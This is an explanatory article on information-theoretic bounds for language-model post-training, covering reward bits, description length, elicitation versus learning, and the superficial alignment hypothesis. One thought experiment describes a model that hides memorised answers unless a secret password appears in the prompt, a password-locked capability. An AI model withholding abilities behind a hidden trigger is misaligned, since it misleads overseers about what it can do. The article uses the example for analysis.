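# Information-theoretic bounds on how much post-training can add to a pretrained model

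## Bits, description length, and what it means for a skill to be already in a model

Pretraining fits a large language model to an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model, using far less data, so that it follows instructions, solves problems or writes working code. Information-theoretic bounds on post-training are mathematical limits, measured in bits, on how much post-training can add to what the model learned in pretraining.

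People argue about these limits because reinforcement learning, now a central method of post-training, seems to use very little information. A model may write a hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) on one problem and receive only a grade of right or wrong. Some researchers conclude that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Others reply that the method works. For example, the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) cites strong gains after as few as ten training steps.

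### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning methods by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, each of which contributes to these adjustments. The resulting model is called the base model.

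Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes the text. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to give those responses a higher probability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the loss does not restrict where these demonstrations come from. A person, a search program or a stronger model may have written them, so by imitation a model can learn behaviour that it would never have produced by itself. But if none of the demonstrations contain the wanted behaviour, the loss gives the model no way to discover it.

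Reinforcement learning does without demonstrations. The model writes its own answer, a grader scores it at the end, and the training algorithm uses the score to make such answers more or less likely. One complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is an episode. Its score R is the reward, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Language-model developers mostly use policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model's rule for choosing what to write next). The aim is to raise the average reward, which in practice they estimate from a batch of sampled answers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out. Each episode pushes the weights in the direction

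(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave it given everything before it, and ∇ log p(yₜ) is the direction of weight change that would raise that probability fastest. The sum runs over the whole answer. The baseline b is usually the average reward over several attempts at the same problem, and R − b is called the advantage.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and one passes. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempt gets a multiplier of +0.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. The same multiplier applies to every token in an attempt, whether or not that token affected the result. If all four attempts fail or all four pass, every multiplier is zero and the problem does not change the weights in that round. The text the model wrote determines the direction of each update, and the reward determines only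 its sign and size.

Developers can let training change all the weights, or they can train a small add-on. The best-known add-on is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model keeps its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each matrix W and uses W′ = W + γBA in its place, where γ is a constant, B is a tall thin matrix and A is a short wide one. The narrow dimension shared by B and A is called the rank. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 8,192 at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 16. A rank-1 add-on can only compute one number from its input and add a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the output. But a model has many matrices, and Thinking Machines counts about three million trainable numbers in a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights.

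### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

Ann picks a whole number from 1 to 1,024 at random, and Ben has to find out which. If Ann simply announces it, how much has Ben learned? Information theory answers with the surprise of the event: an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another. Any particular announcement from Ann had one chance in 1,024, so it carries 10 bits. (The pretraining loss is the same quantity, the model's surprise at the true token.)

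Now suppose that Ann will only say whether a guess is right. Ben guesses 700. With probability 1/1,024 she says yes, and that answer is worth the full 10 bits. Almost always she says no, which is worth about 0.0014 bits, since Ben expected little else. The average surprise of an uncertain outcome is its entropy, and for an outcome with only two possibilities, such as pass or fail, the entropy is

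h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 1/1,024 this comes to about 0.011 bits, roughly 1/900 of the information in the announcement. The function peaks at one bit when p = 1/2 and falls on both sides, to 0.47 bits at p = 1/10 and 0.08 bits at p = 1/100. Ben would do much better to ask whether the number is above 512, and then keep halving the range. Each answer gives him a full bit, so ten answers identify the number, while guessing one number at a time takes about 512 tries on average.

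Entropy depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages therefore never conveys more than one bit per message, however long and complex the messages are. A single bit can pick out a whole novel if the reader already has both candidates. Much of the argument over post-training is about how much the pretrained model already contained.

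Mutual information measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. Write H(X) for the entropy of X and H(X|Y) for the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If X is Ann's number and Y is her reply to a single guess, I(X;Y) is 0.011 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X.

The data-processing inequality concerns what happens to this quantity when someone works on Y. For any function T,

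I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y)

However Ben copies, sorts, or studies Ann's replies, his notes will contain no more information about her number than the replies did. This is because mutual information depends only on probabilities, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain. Processing can rename outcomes, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, or merge them, which can lose information but never add it. Adding random coin flips to the processing does not help. A training run is also a form of processing. Let X be some fact about a task that the base model lacks, and let Y be everything that reaches the training run from outside. The tuned model, meaning the model after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, cannot hold more information about X than the base model and Y held together. The claim that pass-or-fail rewards carry too little information to teach much starts from this limit.

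### Description length

Entropy is defined for a set of possibilities with probabilities, and there may be no natural set for a single object, such as one particular set of tuned weights. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure that doesn't require one. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because a translator from one language to another is itself a program of fixed length.

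A short program can compute the first million binary digits of π, even though they look patternless. The program's length is a fixed amount plus roughly 30 bits to specify "one million". A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. Fewer than one in a thousand binary strings of a given length have a description even ten bits shorter than the string.

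The conditional form, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Kolmogorov's example was the information in a translated novel relative to the original. In the post-training debate, the base model corresponds to the original and the tuned model to the translation. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, apply the idea to tasks instead of objects. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, and the conditional complexity as the same length when the program can also read a model's weights. The reduction in length is the information the model contains about the task. They use this measure to make precise the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's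 knowledge and abilities.

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, and conditional task complexity is uncomputable too. Researchers can still find a recipe and measure its length, which proves that the shortest recipe is no longer than that. In practice, "description length" therefore means the length of the shortest recipe anyone has found. Failing to find a short recipe tells us little about whether one exists.

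### Information, length and computation

People often confuse three separate questions when they argue about post-training: how much information came from outside the model, how long the shortest description of the resulting change is, and how much computation it took to find that change.

The number 1,591 determines its prime factors, 37 and 43, so once the number is given, the factors carry no further information in Shannon's sense. A short program can print them, but few people who read "1,591" know them. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses the general problem, which is called logical omniscience. Formal theories of knowledge usually treat anyone who knows certain facts as knowing everything that follows from them, although a person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem.

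Shannon's theory also ignores the computation needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard definition, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst who lacks the key and the computing power can do nothing with them. Xu and colleagues replace entropy with the smallest average surprise that a limited family of predictors, V, can attain. They define V-information as the amount by which access to the messages lowers that surprise. For predictors that read ordinary language, the V-information is close to zero in the encrypted text and much larger in the decrypted text. Computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality fails for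 this measure. Shannon's inequality still holds for an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

Description length also leaves out computation, both the computation used to find an update and the computation needed to use it. The attempts and computation that go into finding an update are its search cost. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the final program but not the procedure that produced it, so a recipe that took a month to find on a thousand processors counts the same as an equally long one found on the first attempt. The computation needed to use the update afterwards is its run cost. "Try every possible divisor in turn" and "the factors are 37 and 43" are both short recipes for factoring a number, but the first may take years to run if the number is large.

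### Elicitation and learning

Eliciting an ability ordinarily means getting a model to use something it already has. For example, a base model may continue an exam question with another question, as exam papers do, but answer correctly once the prompt makes clear that the user wants an answer. Learning means that the model becomes able to do something it could not do before. Elicitation may not always take fewer bits, a shorter description or less computation than learning.

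Suppose two copies of a model are asked to factor a twelve-digit number that is the product of two six-digit primes. Copy A can do long division but has never seen this number before. Copy B memorised the factors during pretraining but recites them only when the prompt contains a password of 40 random binary digits; otherwise it replies that it cannot help. A training script has copy A try divisors until one works, which takes fewer than a million divisions, and then trains it to remember the result. Copy A has now learned the factors in the ordinary sense, but no information about them came from outside, because the number was in the question and division checks the answer. What it learned takes 20 bits to write down, since either factor determines the other.

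Unlocking copy B is a clear case of elicitation. It takes 40 bits from somebody who knows the password, and the password is a 40-bit recipe, twice as long as the fact that copy A learned. If nobody knows the password, finding it by trial takes about 550 billion attempts on average, each a full run of the model. So elicitation in copy B can require more than learning did in copy A by any of the three measures. Copy B also shows that bits and computation can substitute for each other, since 40 bits of outside help save the whole search.

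A test that distinguishes elicitation from learning has to define what a model "already has". Giving a behaviour some probability is too weak a criterion, because language models give some probability to almost any sequence of tokens. Li and Liu instead use accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training that changes the probabilities of behaviours inside this set is capability elicitation, and post-training that changes the set itself is capability creation. Li and Liu acknowledge that the answer then depends on the budget. If copy A guesses six-digit numbers at random, it will hit one of the two factors about once in 450,000 attempts. With a budget of a million attempts, its factors probably count as accessible and its training as elicitation. Copy B's factors were in its weights all along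 but are out of reach, so unlocking them counts as creation. In ordinary speech, the two labels would be swapped. The definition is still useful to a company that wants to know what its model might do next week. But "the skill was already in the weights" and "the skill was already within reach" are different claims, and evidence for one need not support the other.

A model can also have the components of a skill without being able to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks whether the base model can produce complete solutions within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when given the steps separately. Copy A does any single division easily but does badly on the whole task, because its ordinary answers never string a hundred thousand divisions together. Qu calls such a case composition-limited. Reinforcement learning may then build a combination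 that the model did not have, or it may never sample a success and so have no reward to learn from.

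## The case that a pass-or-fail reward is too thin to teach much

Doubts about how much rewards can teach are older than today's language models. In 2016 Yann LeCun, the head of AI at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. In the version that Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* quotes, the bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in raw data as pretraining does. Supervised learning was the icing and reinforcement learning was the cherry. Researchers at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. According to Synced (2019), they meant that reinforcement learning can supply many reward signals.

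In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw". He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem, three of which reach the right answer, and complained that training also reinforces the wrong turns in those three. Karpathy also said that reinforcement learning can find solutions a human might never come up with, so his complaint was mainly about waste. John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines, the philosopher Toby Ord, and Patel himself have each tried to calculate how much information the reward provides.

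### Deriving the limit

In a training run of N episodes, each graded pass or fail, the final weights depend on the training code, the base model, the prompts, the random seeds used to sample tokens, and the rewards. If everything except the rewards is fixed before the run starts, the model's first answer is fixed too, because the same weights, prompt and seed always give the same tokens. That answer passes or fails, and the training algorithm updates the weights by a fixed rule, so at most two models are possible after one episode. Each of them would give one particular second answer, which again passes or fails, so at most four models are possible after two episodes and at most 2ᴺ after N. Ten episodes allow at most 1,024 final models. Real runs collect a batch of episodes before each update, but this does not raise the limit.

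Different lists of rewards can also lead to the same model. If the baseline is the average reward across the attempts, four passes and four fails both leave the weights unchanged. Four attempts at one problem therefore allow at most 15 different updates, although there are 16 possible lists of scores.

To turn the count into bits, let X be whatever is unknown about the scorer, such as its list of correct answers. Let W be the final weights, R₁ to R_N the rewards, and pᵢ the probability that episode i passes. With the base model, prompts and seeds known throughout,

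I(W;X) ≤ I(R₁,…,R_N;X) ≤ H(R₁,…,R_N) ≤ h(p₁) + h(p₂) + … + h(p_N) ≤ N

The first step is the data-processing inequality, which applies because the final weights are a function of the rewards once the other inputs are fixed. The second step holds because the information a list of rewards carries about anything is at most the list's entropy. The third holds because the entropy of a list is at most the sum of the entropies of its items, and a pass-or-fail reward has entropy h(p). The last holds because h(p) is at most one bit. A run's reward bits are the most information its rewards can carry, which is at most one bit per pass-or-fail episode.

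Strictly, pᵢ is the probability of a pass for someone who knows the seeds, and therefore the exact answer, but not what the scorer accepts. Using the ordinary pass rate instead can only loosen the limit, because the result is, on average, more surprising to someone who knows less.

Schulman and his colleagues derive the same limit for a single update. The direction of the update depends only on the text of the attempt, which the model wrote before the scorer saw it, so given the earlier history of training, only the advantage carries new information about the scorer. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits of that information, whatever the size of the model.

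For a single attempt with a fixed baseline, the scorer's verdict selects one of two possible updates, and choosing between them takes one bit even though each may contain billions of numbers. This answers the common objection that the update must carry more than a bit because its direction has as many entries as the model has weights. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025), which followed an online debate about the Thinking Machines study, compares the direction to a long and complicated lever and the reward to the small force that someone applies to it.

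### What the limit does and does not cover

The limit concerns information about which answers the scorer accepts. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model a thousand new phone numbers, each made of ten random digits. One number takes about 33 bits to specify, and all of them take about 33,000. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so a model with no other source would need at least about 33,000 verdicts to learn the whole list. In practice it would need far more, because a model that guessed whole numbers would have a one-in-ten-billion chance with each guess, and nearly all the verdicts would be fails that carried almost no information.

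The limit doesn't restrict how far the weights move, since one bit can select between two models that differ in every weight. It also doesn't directly restrict how much a model's score can rise. In the previous section's factoring example, copy A learned a number's factors without receiving any information about them from outside. An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from a scorer that checks factorisations, so the limit for such a run is zero bits, but training on the scorer's results may still make a real model better at factoring.

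The derivation also takes the prompts as given and assumes that the scorer's verdict is the only information the model receives during training. Prompts, tool outputs and more detailed scores can add information, and a later section accounts for them.

### The count for two training runs

Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. They argue that a small add-on to the model should have room for so little information, and they found that even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in their reinforcement-learning experiments. They do not argue that the run taught the model nothing new.

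Their other example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training took 10,400 steps, and each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. That makes 10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 episodes. At one bit each, the total is 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, roughly the size of a long novel in plain text. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

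The one-bit figure is a little low for this run. DeepSeek summed two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. If each is pass or fail, the total can take three values and carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which raises the ceiling to 8.4 million bits. Any partial credit would raise it further, but the order of magnitude stays the same.

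On the maths problems, one bit per attempt is probably a large overestimate. Suppose a problem has a single correct answer and five attempts end in 12, 12, 15, 9 and 12. The scorer can pass the attempts that ended in 12, the one that ended in 15, the one that ended in 9, or none of them. With only four possible outcomes, the five verdicts together carry at most log₂ 4, or two bits. *sft v rl* shows that the verdicts on K attempts at such a problem carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits, and fewer if several attempts end in the same answer. For 32 attempts that is about 5 bits, which cuts the MATH total from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

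Even this is attainable only if the 32 guesses are about equally likely to be right, and the chance that none of them is right is about the same as the chance for any one guess. If the right answer could equally well be any of 1,000 numbers and the model tries 32 different ones, the verdicts carry only about 0.36 bits on average, because all 32 usually fail. The post's author admits being rusty on information theory, but the proof is short and uses only counting and the data-processing inequality.

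### Ord's comparison with pretraining

A few million bits may be small or large depending on how much pretraining supplies. Toby Ord makes the comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) by asking how much a model can learn from the computation needed to process one token.

In pretraining, every token brings new information, and Ord estimates how much. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, so naming one token takes about 16 bits when the model knows nothing. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. After that the preceding text makes the next token more and more predictable, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits by the end of pretraining and for most of its length. (Thinking Machines gives a lower figure, about 1 bit per token, for typical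 datasets.)

In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail reward. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ran up to 32,000 tokens, and that its first version used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and its May 2025 version 23,000. He takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for that generation of models, so the reward provides less than 1 bit per episode, or less than 0.0001 bits per token.

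Longer tasks yield even less information per token. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, gave OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task in one test suite, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that the model wrote about a million of the 16 million tokens, so training on such tasks with a single verdict at the end would yield less than 1 bit per million tokens written. Pretraining yields 3 bits per token, which is about 30,000 times as much as the shorter episodes and 3 million times as much as the longer ones.

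Ord's figures are upper limits on the information available, and a model may learn much less under either method. A developer could also give partial credit with a 32-bit score, which would raise the limit to 32 bits per episode, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Some information is also more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters. Ord therefore acknowledges that the argument may be much weaker than it first appears.

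Ord supports the 3-bit figure with a rough check. He estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights, which take up about 30 trillion bits, and that OpenAI trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. But this assumes that a network can fill every bit of every weight with learned information. Thinking Machines cites experiments on synthetic data in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could keep only about 0.2 bits per token. This is still 200,000 times one bit per million tokens, so Ord's conclusion holds even though his check is weak.

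Ord's best guess at why reinforcement learning has still done so well is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what a model learns but not the depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than any human at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made a system worse at learning another, and its superhuman Go player could not have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody set out to teach. Ord therefore expects models to keep improving quickly on whatever developers train them on by reinforcement learning, while showing fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. His explanation still allows a model to learn something new and narrow.

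### Patel's argument from the pass rate

Ord's estimates mostly assume that each verdict carries a full bit, although he mentions in a footnote that this holds only when the model succeeds half the time. Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, focuses on the other cases. He multiplies the number of samples per unit of computation by the bits per sample to get the information gained per unit of computation. Long episodes reduce the number of samples, and Patel adds that the bits per sample are also very small for most of training.

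His example, a model completing "The sky is", works like Ann and Ben's guessing game. In supervised learning, the model sees the correct word, "blue", which carries −log₂ p bits. In reinforcement learning, it might try "halcyon", then "serendipity", and so on through a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Each pass-or-fail reward carries h(p) bits on average.

| Pass rate p | Bits from seeing the correct answer, −log₂ p | Average bits from a pass-or-fail verdict, h(p) | Most that 5.3 million verdicts at this rate could carry |
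|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | about 960 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | about 430,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 million bits |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.5 million bits |

At a pass rate of one in 100,000, the rewards from a run with as many episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would contain fewer bits than this paragraph. A developer would need about 300,000 attempts at such a problem to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

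Reinforcement learning with a bare verdict never gives more information per sample, on average, than supervised learning. It seems to at p = 0.9 only if h(p) is compared with −log₂ p. Readers who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast page pointed out that −log₂ p is the surprise when the model's favoured answer turns out to be right, while h(p) is an average over passes and fails. With only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals the other, so both methods give 0.47 bits on average at p = 0.9. With more than two, seeing the correct answer is always worth more. One reader worked out an example in which the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing the correct answer is worth about 1.49 bits on average, and a verdict on the model's own guess about 0.91. The correction makes Patel's case a little stronger.

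His claim that the pass rate belongs on a logarithmic scale is less secure. It assumes that each tenfold improvement takes about the same computation. On that scale, verdicts carry much information only in a short stretch near the end of training. Several readers objected that the power laws he relies on describe the error rate, and only roughly, when the model is already good. If each tenfold cut in the error rate takes the same computation, then going from a 90% pass rate to 99% takes about as much as reaching 90% in the first place, and most of the computation would go into the range where verdicts still carry a fair amount of information. Nobody has settled which picture fits reinforcement learning better. His simpler observation that the pass rate is tiny for most of training on many hard tasks still stands, and one of the critics shares it.

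A low pass rate also makes training unsteady. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, 16 attempts at a question will all fail about 98% of the time, and the question then contributes nothing to that update. Occasionally one attempt passes, and the update moves sharply towards whatever the model wrote in that attempt.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* defends reinforcement learning against much of this argument, but it agrees with Patel here and accepts that rewards could never teach a model a language from scratch. It describes how developers work around the problem with what they call mid-training, in which they continue ordinary next-token training on data that resembles the target task until the model passes often enough for rewards to be useful.

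### From "few bits" to "only elicitation"

Many people conclude from these numbers that reinforcement learning can only elicit abilities the base model already has. Neither Thinking Machines nor Ord goes that far. Patel does, writing "Of course that's the case" about the claim that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards only brings out what is latent in the pretrained model. He reasons that if the pretrained model's pass rate had been too low at the start, the pass-or-fail rewards would have carried too little information for the model to learn at all.

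The total of 5.3 million bits doesn't by itself show that a pass-or-fail reward can't teach a new skill, because a skill may need fewer bits from outside than it takes to write down. Phone numbers have to be supplied in full because nobody can work them out, but the factors of a number can be calculated. A model that learned a better way to search for proofs might also need fewer bits, since it could build the method out of things it already knows and use the verdicts only to check whether the method worked. The total is also large by some standards, since a 670-kilobyte program would be a substantial piece of software.

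Patel's own reason is better because it doesn't depend on the size of the total. If a model almost never passes a task, the rewards carry almost no information, so reinforcement learning has to start from tasks the model sometimes passes. Thinking Machines likewise says that a model that never earns a reward has an advantage with zero entropy and won't learn anything.

But the pass rate that matters during training is the current model's, while the conclusion is about the base model. Suppose a base model passes easy problems 30% of the time, medium ones 1% of the time and hard ones once in ten million attempts. Training on the easy problems might raise its pass rate on medium ones to 20%, and training on those might then let it solve some hard ones. The rewards would carry plenty of information at every stage, so Patel's requirement would hold, yet the tuned model would solve problems that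 the base model almost never solved.

To rule this out, Patel must also assume that success on easier tasks doesn't raise the pass rate on harder ones by much, so that whatever is out of the base model's reach at the start of training stays out of reach. This assumption doesn't follow from the information limit, and it fits poorly with Patel's practical advice. He recommends giving the model harder tasks as it improves, which makes sense only if the improvement carries over to those tasks. He also accepts that the Go program AlphaGo learned a genuinely new strategy by playing against itself.

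## The case that a tuned model is only a short description away from its base

The argument from rewards limits how much information can enter a model during training. Other researchers measure how much the model changes. They argue that if the difference between the base model and the tuned model fits into a few kilobytes, while pretraining takes terabytes of text, the base model must already have contained nearly everything the tuned model can do.

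The rewards in the previous section's reinforcement-learning run on MATH carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Someone with the base model, the training code, the prompts and the random seeds could rebuild the tuned model from the list of passes and fails by repeating the run and reading each reward off the list instead of scoring the answer. (The computers would have to reproduce every rounding error, which is hard in practice but possible in principle.) Given the base model, the prompts and the seeds, the tuned model therefore has a description of at most 40 kilobytes plus the code, even if training changed all eight billion weights.

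### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known form of the argument comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at Meta fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. Three quarters of the examples were questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

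At about one bit per token, the rate Thinking Machines gives for typical datasets, the 1,000 examples come to about 94 kilobytes. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their test prompts included everyday requests, such as for parenting advice and a recipe. People judge answers to such requests mostly on tone, layout and general knowledge, so the experiment is good evidence about style but weak evidence about skills.

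The hypothesis also left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and critics interpreted it differently. Raghavendra and colleagues and, separately, Nathan Lambert took it to mean that a little fine-tuning should quickly bring a model to its best score on a task. They found many tasks on which scores kept rising with much more training. Chen and colleagues objected in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) that earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods work to some degree. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can do after training only its output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. By that definition, mathematical reasoning needed more than superficial knowledge.

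### Measuring a task by its shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to settle the argument by replacing the vague words with task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. A task T, in their definition, consists of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a scoring rule. For school maths, an input is a word problem, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of T at score d is

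C(T, d) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ d }

If the program P can also read a model's weights θ, the definition becomes

C(T, d | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ d }

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems without a model has to contain arithmetic, planning and a lot of English, so it is presumably very long. If the program can use the model's weights θ, a few lines that load and prompt the model may be enough.

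A task's complexity never falls as the required score rises, because any program that reaches 90% also reaches 80%. Access to a model never makes a task more complex, because the program can ignore the weights. C(T, d) is at most C(T, d | θ) plus the description length of θ, up to a constant, because a program without access to the model could include a copy of the weights.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, d)-adaptable to a task if C(T, d | θ) ≤ b. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a model, and that a pretrained model is adaptable to them with a small b and a high d. The researchers found no principled cut-off for "small" or "high", so they plot the best score at every program length. This is also how they answer Raghavendra and Lambert, since a short program may bring a model to a good score while the last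 few points need a far longer one.

The experiments measure only the conditional complexity, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program that solves maths problems without a pretrained model. The first half of the claim, that the tasks are complex without a model, is therefore an assumption, although a very plausible one for translation or school maths.

### How to count the bits

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones in three ways, each based on an older argument for the hypothesis.

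A data program contains compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them. When it runs, it decompresses the examples, trains the base model on them, and then answers questions. Arithmetic coding compresses the examples using the base model's probabilities. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text the model predicts well takes very few. An adapter program contains the trained weights of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits each. A prompt program does not change the model's weights. It contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

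The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the size of its data, adapter or prompt. Python and all its public libraries don't count towards the length, including the libraries that load, run and train language models. A researcher could make a program look shorter by hiding the answers in a library, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues say the most specialised library they used was one for compressing text with a language model. Leaving out the libraries matters much more for a program of a few hundred bytes, where the script is most of the length, than for one of several megabytes.

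### What the short programs achieved

The experiments used three base models whose developers publish the training data, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). The tasks were GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable rules such as "use only lowercase". With an empty prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems.

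| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.)

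The 4,358-bit program probably contains even less information than its length suggests, because the shortest programs were mostly prompt programs, whose script alone takes about 3,700 bits. That would leave around 650 bits, or 80 bytes, for the compressed prompt. A large part of the jump to 72.2% presumably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give, as with the exam question in the first section, which is elicitation in the ordinary sense. A program 275 times as long added only another 6.2 points, and still longer ones gave no substantial improvement.

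The 6.2-gigabyte figure for SmolLM3, which looks like a counterexample, is almost certainly the size of the whole fine-tuned model written out weight by weight, since three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about 48 billion bits. A shorter program should exist. The GSM8K training data compress to about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the fine-tuning would rebuild the same weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did try data programs with the full dataset, but at higher learning rates (the size of each training step) than some of their full-model runs used, which may be why they missed it. All their lengths are upper bounds, and this one seems to be more than a thousand times too high.

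Running the same search on models with random weights shows how much pretraining contributes. With the Olmo3-7B architecture, the best score on GSM8K was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights. Both searches had the same training examples and code, so the difference must come from what pretraining put into the weights. On IFEval, the random model scored 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%. Meaningless text can satisfy some IFEval instructions, such as avoiding commas, which helps explain the random model's score.

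They then repeated the search on the released post-trained models. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and increasing program length beyond 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, made almost no difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think this gives a precise meaning to the idea that post-training brings knowledge to the surface. In their reading, pretraining makes a high score possible with a long program, and post-training shortens the program needed.

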